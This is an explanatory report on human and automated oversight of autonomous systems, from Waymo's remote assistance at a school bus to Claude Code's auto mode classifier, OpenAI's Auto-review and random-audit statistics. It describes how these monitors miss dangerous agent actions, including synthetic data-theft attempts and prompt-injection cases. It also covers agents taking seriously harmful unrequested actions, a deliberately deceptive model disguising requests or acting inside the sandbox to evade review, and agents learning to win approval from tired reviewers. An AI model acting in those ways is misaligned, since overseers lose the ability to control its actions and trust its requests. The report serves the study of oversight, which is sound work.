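At a hearing in March 2026, Waymo declined to tell city officials when it would have enough capacity to respond faster in an emergency, according to SFCTA. San Diego's transit agency cited the blackout when it objected to Waymo's expansion in California. Staff at the state commission ruled that the objection raised policy questions outside their review. They still asked Waymo for its procedures during major disruptions, and approved the expansion in August, according to CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026).

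### A wrong answer in Austin

Shortly before 8 am on 12 January 2026, a school bus in Austin, Texas, stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the US National Transportation Safety Board, reports that an empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. The car sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An assistant in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus with the stop arms still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus illegally, but there was no crash.

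Waymo cars had passed stopped school buses before. In the earliest case that Waymo identified, on 22 September 2025, a car slowed to 5 mph and then drove on before the bus had retracted its stop arm, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*. Waymo recalled the software of 3,067 cars in December. In the January event, the software stopped and sent a relevant question to a person, as a designer of a deferral system would want, but the person gave the wrong answer.

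Markey's office questions whether the assistant had a US driving licence and whether a slow connection had delivered out-of-date information, but neither seems a likely explanation. Waymo lets assistants abroad work with a local licence, but this one was in Michigan. A delay of a fraction of a second would hardly have mattered, because both the bus and the car were standing still. The safety board had not determined the cause when it published its account in March. Talk 1370 reports that the board later added another Austin case, from 25 March, to the investigation.

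Markey's office has a stronger point about the car's ability to reject bad advice. All seven companies had assured the senator that their vehicles would ignore dangerous guidance, but this car did not. A car asks for help because its own evidence is weak, and it needs good evidence to overrule an assistant safely. Its ability to reject advice therefore gives the least protection in the situations where it most needs help.

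One remedy would be to require a second assistant to confirm any "No" to this question, because wrongly treating a bus as inactive could kill a child, while wrongly treating it as active would delay a passenger by a minute or two. If each assistant were wrong 1% of the time and their mistakes were independent, both would be wrong once in 10,000 times. Their mistakes would be less independent if they looked at the same poor picture.

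A single case does not show how often assistants are wrong. Calculating that would require the number of questions about school buses and the number answered correctly, and Waymo has published neither.

### How users answer a coding agent

A coding agent usually sends its questions to the person who gave it the task, so a surge of questions from one agent doesn't delay other users. That person's tolerance for interruptions limits how many it can ask.

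Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts. This alone is weak evidence that they have stopped reading the prompts, because most of the commands are probably safe, as Anthropic acknowledges. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfectly careful user would approve 99.9% of them. The experiment with 1,053 testers is better evidence of careless approval, because the researchers knew which commands were dangerous.

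Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before starting work. A plan gives users more to disagree with, since it may be safe and still not be what they wanted. The rejection rate may therefore be high partly because the question is more useful, and not only because users read more attentively.

Many users have responded to the prompts by turning them off:

- A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks.
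- 62% of users have either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer.
- As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that approves certain shell commands automatically. Nearly all of these users had rules broad enough to allow practically any command.

The share of users with such rules was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. The models of reviewer fatigue leave out the possibility that users can change the settings to stop all queries, including the few that matter.

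### Autonomy and experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how people's supervision of Claude Code varies with experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often while it worked, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

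Anthropic interprets this as a shift in how users supervise the agent as they gain experience, from approving each step in advance to letting it work and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible for a typical turn, which lasts about 45 seconds, but less so for the longest turns. The longest turn in 1,000 grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, and few people would watch a screen for that long.

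Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions). Another 17% of interruptions came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The study does not show how many harmful actions users noticed in time, and interrupting an agent after it has deleted a file does not restore the file. The comparison may also reflect a preference for less supervision that experienced users had from the start. It covers people who had signed up since mid-September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by early 2026 was an unusually heavy user.

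Claude Code also stops by itself to ask questions. It did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and its questions increased faster with complexity than users' interruptions did. It offered a choice between approaches in 35% of these stops, tried to clarify a vague or incomplete request in 13%, and sought approval or confirmation for an action in only 11%. Anthropic notes that some of the questions may have been unnecessary or badly timed.

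In Anthropic's data on companies that build their own agents with its models, people supervised difficult work less closely. A human was involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% of actions on complex ones. Approving every step becomes impractical when a task has hundreds.

### How auto mode decides

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three routes that an action can take in auto mode:

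1. Actions that only read or search files go ahead, as do those that a narrow rule set by the user allows. Auto mode suspends the very broad rules.
2. Edits to files inside the project also go ahead, because the user can review and undo them later with version control.
3. Everything else goes to the automated check, a language model that reads the user's messages and the agent's actions. This includes shell commands and changes outside the project.

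The check does not receive the agent's own explanations, so the agent cannot use them to get something approved. It also does not receive the web pages and files the agent has read, where an attacker might have hidden instructions.

It works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons about the action before deciding. In Anthropic's tests, the first stage alone would have blocked 85 of every 1,000 harmless actions, and the two together blocked only four. However, adding the second stage raised the number of missed attacks from 18 to 57 in every 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data to an unauthorised place.

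When the check blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way instead of working around the block. It may also ask the user for permission. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. If no user is present, it stops running.

This rule for asking a person is triggered by repeated blocks, not by novelty or the check's uncertainty. With four false alarms per 1,000 harmless actions, a session would need about 5,000 checked actions to reach 20 mistaken blocks, so the fallback will seldom interrupt a user whose agent is behaving well.

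The fallback offers less protection against a dangerous agent, because actions that the check misses do not count towards the limit. Anthropic found that the check missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions that Claude had attempted in real sessions. If an agent made three dangerous attempts, each with an independent 17% chance of being missed, there would be a 43% chance that at least one got through before the fallback applied.

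With only 52 actions, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The sample might also be too easy. Anthropic collected it from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so it contains no dangerous actions that everyone overlooked.

Auto mode became the default for new sessions on several of Anthropic's plans in August 2026. It is the default on every plan from version 2.1.283 of Claude Code, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Anthropic still recommends that people review changes to important production systems themselves.

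### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, normally works inside a sandbox that limits which files it can change and cuts off its network access. It used to need the user's approval, or a rule the user had written, to do anything outside the sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a second AI agent that can now decide whether to allow such actions.

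In an example of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, Codex carried out 9,280 in the sandbox, and Auto-review examined the other 720. It approved 713 and denied seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. The user therefore had to answer three queries instead of 720.

Each of those three queries came after a denial, so a much larger share of them should involve a real problem, which should make users less likely to miss one. Trębacz and colleagues don't report how users answered the remaining queries, so it is unknown whether this happens with Auto-review.

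Auto-review caught 90.3% of synthetic cases in which an agent went beyond what the user wanted, and 99.3% of those in which hidden instructions led the agent to run malicious code or send data out. If five of the 720 actions in the example had gone too far, Auto-review would have let through about one such action in every 20,000 actions without asking the user. OpenAI's testers also found ways to mislead it into approving commands.

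Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review would not stop a model that deliberately hid its intentions. Such a model could make its requests look harmless, or do its damage inside the sandbox, which Auto-review doesn't check.

### Serious harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared auto mode with manual approval in real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded how harmful the agent's actions were and how explicitly the user had asked for them. Serious harm meant damage at least as bad as deleting rows from a live company database. The agent took a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

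These percentages describe only flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions its systems flagged in each mode. Suppose there were 100,000 sessions in each mode, and the systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 3,000 auto mode sessions. Serious harm would then have occurred in 63 of the flagged manual sessions and 72 of the flagged auto mode sessions, so auto mode would be slightly worse overall despite its lower percentage. If the systems flagged auto mode sessions less often than manual ones, auto mode's real advantage would be larger than it appears from the percentages.

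The two groups of users may also have differed, since auto mode was not yet the default and the people who chose it may have used it for different kinds of work. All the sessions came from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data for training and analysis. A fairer comparison would assign the mode at random and grade a random sample of all sessions, though serious harm may be so rare that the sample would have to be very large.

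### An independent stress test of auto mode

The ambiguous tasks in Ji and colleagues' test of auto mode were of four ordinary kinds: cleaning up code branches, cancelling jobs, restarting services and deleting old build files. The researchers varied how clearly the user described the target, how many things the action could affect and how risky the environment was. Another Claude model judged whether each action went beyond what the user had authorised, and people verified its judgments, according to Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*

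The table sets these results beside Anthropic's own. Anthropic's 0.4% comes from a separate set of 10,000 real actions.

| Test | Actions to block | Missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, real sessions | 52 | 17% | 0.4% |
| Anthropic, synthetic data theft | 1,000 | 5.7% | 0.4% |
| Anthropic, commands shown to testers | 1,053 | 11% | Not reported |
| Ji and colleagues, all actions | 142 | 81% | 20% |
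| Ji and colleagues, actions that reached the check | 91 | 70% | 32% |

The published rates imply that the check stopped 27 of the 142 actions that auto mode should have blocked, let 64 through, and never received the other 51. Those 51 were edits to project files, which the agent often resorted to because the command-line tool it expected was missing. The tool would usually be there in an ordinary working environment, so fewer actions might escape the check this way.

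Of the actions that did reach the check, it blocked 30% of those it should have blocked and 32% of those it should have allowed, no better than chance on these tasks. Missing tools do not explain these results. The check seems to have responded to how alarming an action looked. Auto mode missed 94% of unauthorised actions that affected a single object, but 78% of those with the widest reach. Moving from a low-risk to a high-risk environment raised the share of harmless actions it blocked from 9% to 35%.

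Anthropic's account of its own misses points to the same weakness. In most of the cases it examined, the check recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a request to "clean up" some proposed code changes does not authorise the agent to overwrite the project's shared history. Ji and colleagues' tasks consist almost entirely of such cases, so the 81% is not an estimate for everyday use. A command that sends passwords to a stranger is wrong whatever the user said, so the 5.7% is little guide to how the check handles vague requests.

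Asking a person is also most useful when a request is ambiguous. Only the user knows which branches count as old, and one short question would settle it. But auto mode does not ask about an action that its check allows, so the user is asked only if the agent decides to ask. In HiL-Bench, agents often left such gaps unresolved.

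## What remains unseen when questions become rare

A coding agent that stops asking questions may be encountering fewer problems or just detecting fewer of them. If the query rate of a bank's cheque reader falls from 10% to 2%, the cause is similarly unclear. The program may have learned from the clerks' answers. Its novelty detector may have stopped detecting unfamiliar cheques, perhaps because a new scanner makes all cheques look alike. Or a manager may have raised the threshold for asking to shorten the queue.

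### What the query rate leaves out

The table gives invented figures for 100,000 cheques.

| Situation | Queries | Program's errors | Errors sent to a clerk | Silent errors | Queries that reveal an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fall | 10,000 | 4,000 | 3,000 | 1,000 | 30% |
| Program has learned | 2,000 | 800 | 600 | 200 | 30% |
| Detector has gone blind | 2,000 | 4,000 | 400 | 3,600 | 20% |
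| Manager raised the threshold | 2,000 | 4,000 | 1,400 | 2,600 | 70% |

The query rate is the same in the last three rows, but the number of silent errors varies by a factor of 18. The bank can see the figures in the last column, but they are a poor guide to silent errors. They look best after the manager raised the threshold, when silent errors had more than doubled.

*Auditing the Judge* (2026) gives an identity that explains the difficulty:

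selective risk = e × (1 − r) / (1 − q)

Here e is the share of all outputs that are wrong, r is the share of those errors that the system sends for review, and q is the query rate. The bank knows q and can use the clerks' answers to calculate e × r, the share of cheques that were both misread and queried. But a program that is wrong 4% of the time and sends 10% of its errors to a clerk has the same e × r as one that is wrong 0.5% of the time and sends 80%. Outsiders often know even less. Robotaxi companies, for example, don't publish their query rates.

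### Answers only where the system asked

*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) describes the same gap in bail decisions. A court finds out whether a defendant would return for trial only if the judge releases that defendant. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) gives the example of a lender testing an AI system on old loan applications. If the system would have refused a loan that an officer approved, the lender can check the repayment record to see which was right, but it has no such record for loans that the officer refused and the system would have approved.

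A system that defers learns the correct answer only for the inputs it asks about. Suppose the cheque reader confidently reads one customer's sevens as ones. No clerk sees those cheques, so if the bank retrains the program on the clerks' answers, the data won't include a correction. If the bank also trains the program on readings that no clerk checked, the wrong readings become training labels. Each new version may repeat the mistake unless the customer complains.

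Lakkaraju and colleagues' remedy, contraction, relies on some judges being more lenient than others. Researchers start with the defendants a lenient judge released, use the algorithm to choose the riskiest of them to jail until the release rate matches a stricter judge's, and compare the outcomes with that judge's. A deferral system with a single threshold has no such variation, so the operator has to create some by checking cases at random.

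Ordinary software tests do not replace the human attention lost when questions become rare. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) examined silent failures in a language-model agent system with 4,286 tests and 827 governance checks, all of which passed during most of the incidents. The most productive way to detect failures was to have a person look at the product as a user would. Because the study collected failures that the tests had missed, it exaggerates how weak the tests were, but it shows that many failures can occur while a large set of tests passes.

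### How many random audits are enough

An audit checks an input that the system handled without asking. If the selective risk is p, the chance that n random audits find no errors is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so an operator who finds no errors in n audits can be 95% confident that the selective risk is below 3/n. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended this rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication, and credited it to Hanley.

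The rule assumes that auditors recognise every error. If they notice only a share s, the number of audits needed rises to 3/(p × s). The last column sets s to 13.6%, the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers blocked.

| Selective risk to rule out | Audits if auditors notice every error | Audits if they notice 13.6% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 2,200 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 22,000 |
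| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 220,000 |

At a minute each, 30,000 audits take 500 hours and 220,000 take about 3,700. Even a good system will probably fail the test. If its true selective risk is 1 in 20,000, half the limit, 30,000 audits have only a 22% chance of finding no errors. After a single error, the operator needs about 47,000 audits in total to support the same claim.

An auditor whose job is to find errors may notice far more than 13.6% of them. But an auditor looking for one error in 10,000 cases works under the conditions that produce the low-prevalence effect. The operator can estimate s by planting known errors, but only for the kinds of error planted. If auditors cannot recognise some kind of error, they will not find it however many cases they audit.

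Random audits are much better at finding common failures than rare ones. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes checking whether an organisation's staff still understand the research that AI produces for them. If a quarter of contributions would fail an audit, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 1 in 10,000 would fail, it takes about 46,000 audits to have the same chance.

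### Auditing riskier cases more often

An operator can reduce the number of audits by concentrating them where errors are likely. Suppose a system handles a million inputs without asking and makes 100 errors, 80 of them among the 50,000 inputs with the lowest confidence and 20 among the other 950,000. The most efficient plan is to audit about 3,800 inputs from the first group and 8,300 from the second. Each error found in the first group counts as 13, because the auditors checked one input in 13, and each error found in the second counts as 114. These 12,100 audits estimate the total number of errors as precisely as 30,000 audits of inputs drawn at random from the whole million.

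*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) applies the same principle to human ratings, using fewer human reviews where an automated judge predicts them well. It saves the most when the judge is much more reliable on some kinds of cases than others. For even rarer failures, *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) calculates that estimating a rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error of 1 in a million takes about ten million random samples. Its method learns where a model's failures cluster and samples there.

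An operator may stop auditing the cases that look safe. These include any seven that the system misreads with confidence, so some audits must remain random. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) builds this into the rule for asking. The system sends every case below a confidence threshold to an auditor and spot-checks the others at a small random rate. An error found by a spot check makes the system ask more often, and an error among the cases it would have sent anyway makes it ask slightly less often. With spot checks on 1% of confident cases and a target of letting 10% of errors through, the increase is 890 times as large as the decrease, because each spot-checked error represents about 100 that nobody saw.

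The share of errors that escape ends up close to the target no matter how the inputs change or how bad the confidence scores are. But the guarantee is weak when errors are rare. At a 1% spot-check rate, its margin includes 100 divided by the total number of errors. That term is one percentage point after 10,000 errors, but 100 points after 100 errors, which guarantees nothing. The proof also assumes that the auditor is always right.

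### Slower detection of change

Audits also have to reveal when a system gets worse. If it takes 200 audits to detect a rise in errors, a system that audits 1% of its cases will handle 20,000 cases before anyone notices, and one that audits 0.1% will handle 200,000.

Monitoring inputs can help detect changes in a model's error rate sooner, but it cannot replace labels. Cao (2026), in *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring*, took an income-prediction model trained on Californian census data and applied it elsewhere. Average inputs in Washington, DC and South Dakota differed from California's by similar amounts, but the model's error rate fell from 17.1% to 14.9% in DC and rose to 27.8% in South Dakota.

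Errors can also increase when the inputs stay the same. If a new guideline halves the safe dose of a medicine, prescriptions may look just as they did before, but the program's old answers are now dangerous. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) explains that no monitor without labels can detect such a change, because anything it computes from the inputs will have the same distribution as before. A novelty trigger would therefore not prompt the system to consult a human.

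Cao simulated changes of this kind, with three monitors and a limited budget for labels. One monitor used only its past labels to decide when to request more, another requested labels when the inputs seemed to shift, and the third combined both methods.

| Share of cases labelled in normal conditions | Cases before alarm, past labels only | Cases before alarm, combined | Runs with no alarm in 200,000 cases, inputs only |
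|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4,906 | 9,614 | 153 of 500 |
| 0.5% | 8,417 | 17,597 | 316 of 500 |
| 0.2% | 18,957 | 41,934 | 458 of 500 |

When a harmful change did alter the inputs, the monitor that tracked them raised an alarm after roughly 1,100 to 2,200 cases, even on the smallest budget. The best monitor without access to the inputs took 3 to 13 times as long. But the input monitor also reacted to the harmless change in DC, where it requested labels for 99.8% of cases. A real reviewer would have had to supply those labels even though the model had improved.

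Late labels also slow a system's recovery from a change. In a test on tissue images, *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) found that delaying labels by 100 steps lengthened recovery by about 44%, because the system had to stay cautious until it could confirm that it was safe again.

Audits also go out of date. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, proved that past audits cannot establish the current error rate without an assumption about how fast it can change. Suppose an operator wants to show that the rate is now below 1 in 10,000, and assumes it has risen by at most 1 in 20,000 since the audits. The operator then needs 60,000 audits to show that the earlier rate was below 1 in 20,000. If the rate could have risen by as much as 1 in 10,000, no number of past audits is enough.

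Cutting audits can increase total human work. Deng simulated a fraud team that could automate decisions only where recent audits supported it. On e-commerce data with labels arriving three days late, people reviewed 27.0% of all transactions at an audit rate of 5%, 23.2% at 10%, 29.5% at 20% and 37.6% at 30%. At 5%, the team had too little evidence to automate some safe decisions. Above 10%, the audits took more time than they saved.

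### Bainbridge's argument about lost practice

All these calculations depend on auditors and reviewers staying as good as they were. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automation itself makes this unlikely. She wrote about industrial plants and aircraft, where a person takes over when the automatic controls fail.

An operator who only watches gets no practice, and both manual skill and quick recall of knowledge depend on regular use. Yet when a person must take over, something has usually gone wrong, and the task requires more skill than average. The operator also lacks a picture of what the plant is doing. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran plants by hand might arrive up to half an hour before their shift to form that picture. The first generation of automated plants relied on people who had learned by running the process manually, but later operators would not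 have that experience.

A clerk who used to type in 500 cheque amounts a day and now sees only the ten worst is in a similar position. Those ten require judgment that the clerk acquired partly from ordinary cheques, which a newly hired clerk never sees. The colonoscopy studies give only mixed evidence that skill declines.

Bainbridge recommended that operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator. Simulators cannot reproduce unknown faults, so the training should teach general strategies for solving problems. The most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may therefore need the most spending on training. A company that justifies automation by its savings on staff could easily leave out that cost.

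### Coding agents and their overseers

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, extend this argument to AI agents, claiming that "oversight degrades the overseer". Users must pursue their own goals while checking a fast stream of plans, commands and explanations. They get used to approving, do less of the underlying work, and become less able to judge it. Mitchell and colleagues add a feedback loop that Bainbridge did not consider. If developers train agents on approvals as a sign of success, the agents may learn to produce confident, simplified plans that a tired person will approve.

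They propose six kinds of remedy:

- Friction makes the reviewer think first, for example by recording their own judgment before they see the agent's.
- Decision design saves attention by grouping related changes into one review and leaving mechanical checks to software.
- Behavioural monitoring looks for shorter reviews with unchanged approval rates, and plants known errors to see who catches them.
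- Training includes regular work without AI.
- Scheduling provides breaks, shifts and rotation between tasks.
- Role design gives the job to someone who has the expertise and gains nothing from approving.

Planted errors need to be used carefully. Bainbridge warned that deliberately making a computer fail more often would destroy the operator's trust in it. Airports partly avoid this problem by telling screeners afterwards that an image was fake. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may change their behaviour just to score well, for instance by leaving a prompt open longer without reading it.

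This position paper reports no new experiment. Some of its evidence comes from brain recordings of people writing essays with a language model and from developers' accounts of their own boredom, neither of which measures how well reviewers catch errors. Much of it also concerns people fatigued by too many prompts. A system that rarely asks would relieve that fatigue but worsen the loss of practice, so its operator would need the training more than the breaks.

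### The case for fewer queries

When a system asks fewer questions, reviewers can spend more time on each one, and a larger share of the questions can involve real problems. In tests on unsafe chatbot responses, text annotation and image labels, Gibbs and colleagues' methods kept the share of undetected errors close to the target with less review than random auditing. The auditor in these tests was always right, so any benefit from better attention would be in addition to these results.

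Automated review may also be better than the human approvals it replaces. An operator loses little by removing those approvals if an automated check catches far more dangerous commands, as it did in Anthropic's experiment. Bainbridge partly supports this view, concluding that people cannot watch for unlikely abnormalities for long and that automatic alarms must do it, but then asks who will notice when the alarm fails. The agent system in *When Errors Become Narratives* used a language model to criticise each day's outputs. The model found real faults, including a fabrication, but it had bugs too, one of which made it report a truncation that had not happened.

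The two arguments are about different queries. Automated review could handle the routine ones better than people did, while human reviewers get worse at the few they still see. Whether oversight improves overall depends on how much harm mistakes on those few can cause and how fast reviewers lose skill.

A long randomised trial could measure this. One group of reviewers would answer queries at the current rate and another a tenth as many, with the same planted errors in both queues. A third group would also get the lower rate but spend some of the saved time doing the work without AI. Separate auditors would check random samples of the inputs the system handled alone. If the second group still caught as many planted errors after a year, and fewer errors escaped overall, the case for fewer queries would be strong. If the second group's catch rate started high and then fell, while the third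 group's did not, that would support Bainbridge's argument and the remedy of regular work without AI. Detecting a fall in the catch rate from 80% to 70% would take about 300 planted errors per group, or ten for each of 30 reviewers, and more if the reviewers differed greatly in ability.

D'Amour explains that Ben-Michael and colleagues proved that a randomised trial can measure the difference between two systems in which people make the final decisions, even though selective labels hide some outcomes. For an AI system acting alone on past cases, the same data give only a range, because nobody knows what would have happened in cases that the AI would have approved but the person refused.

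Operators could provide some of the evidence without a trial. If a bank published its query rate, its threshold changes, its random audits and the errors they found, and the share of planted errors its auditors caught, outsiders could work out which row of the first table applied to it.
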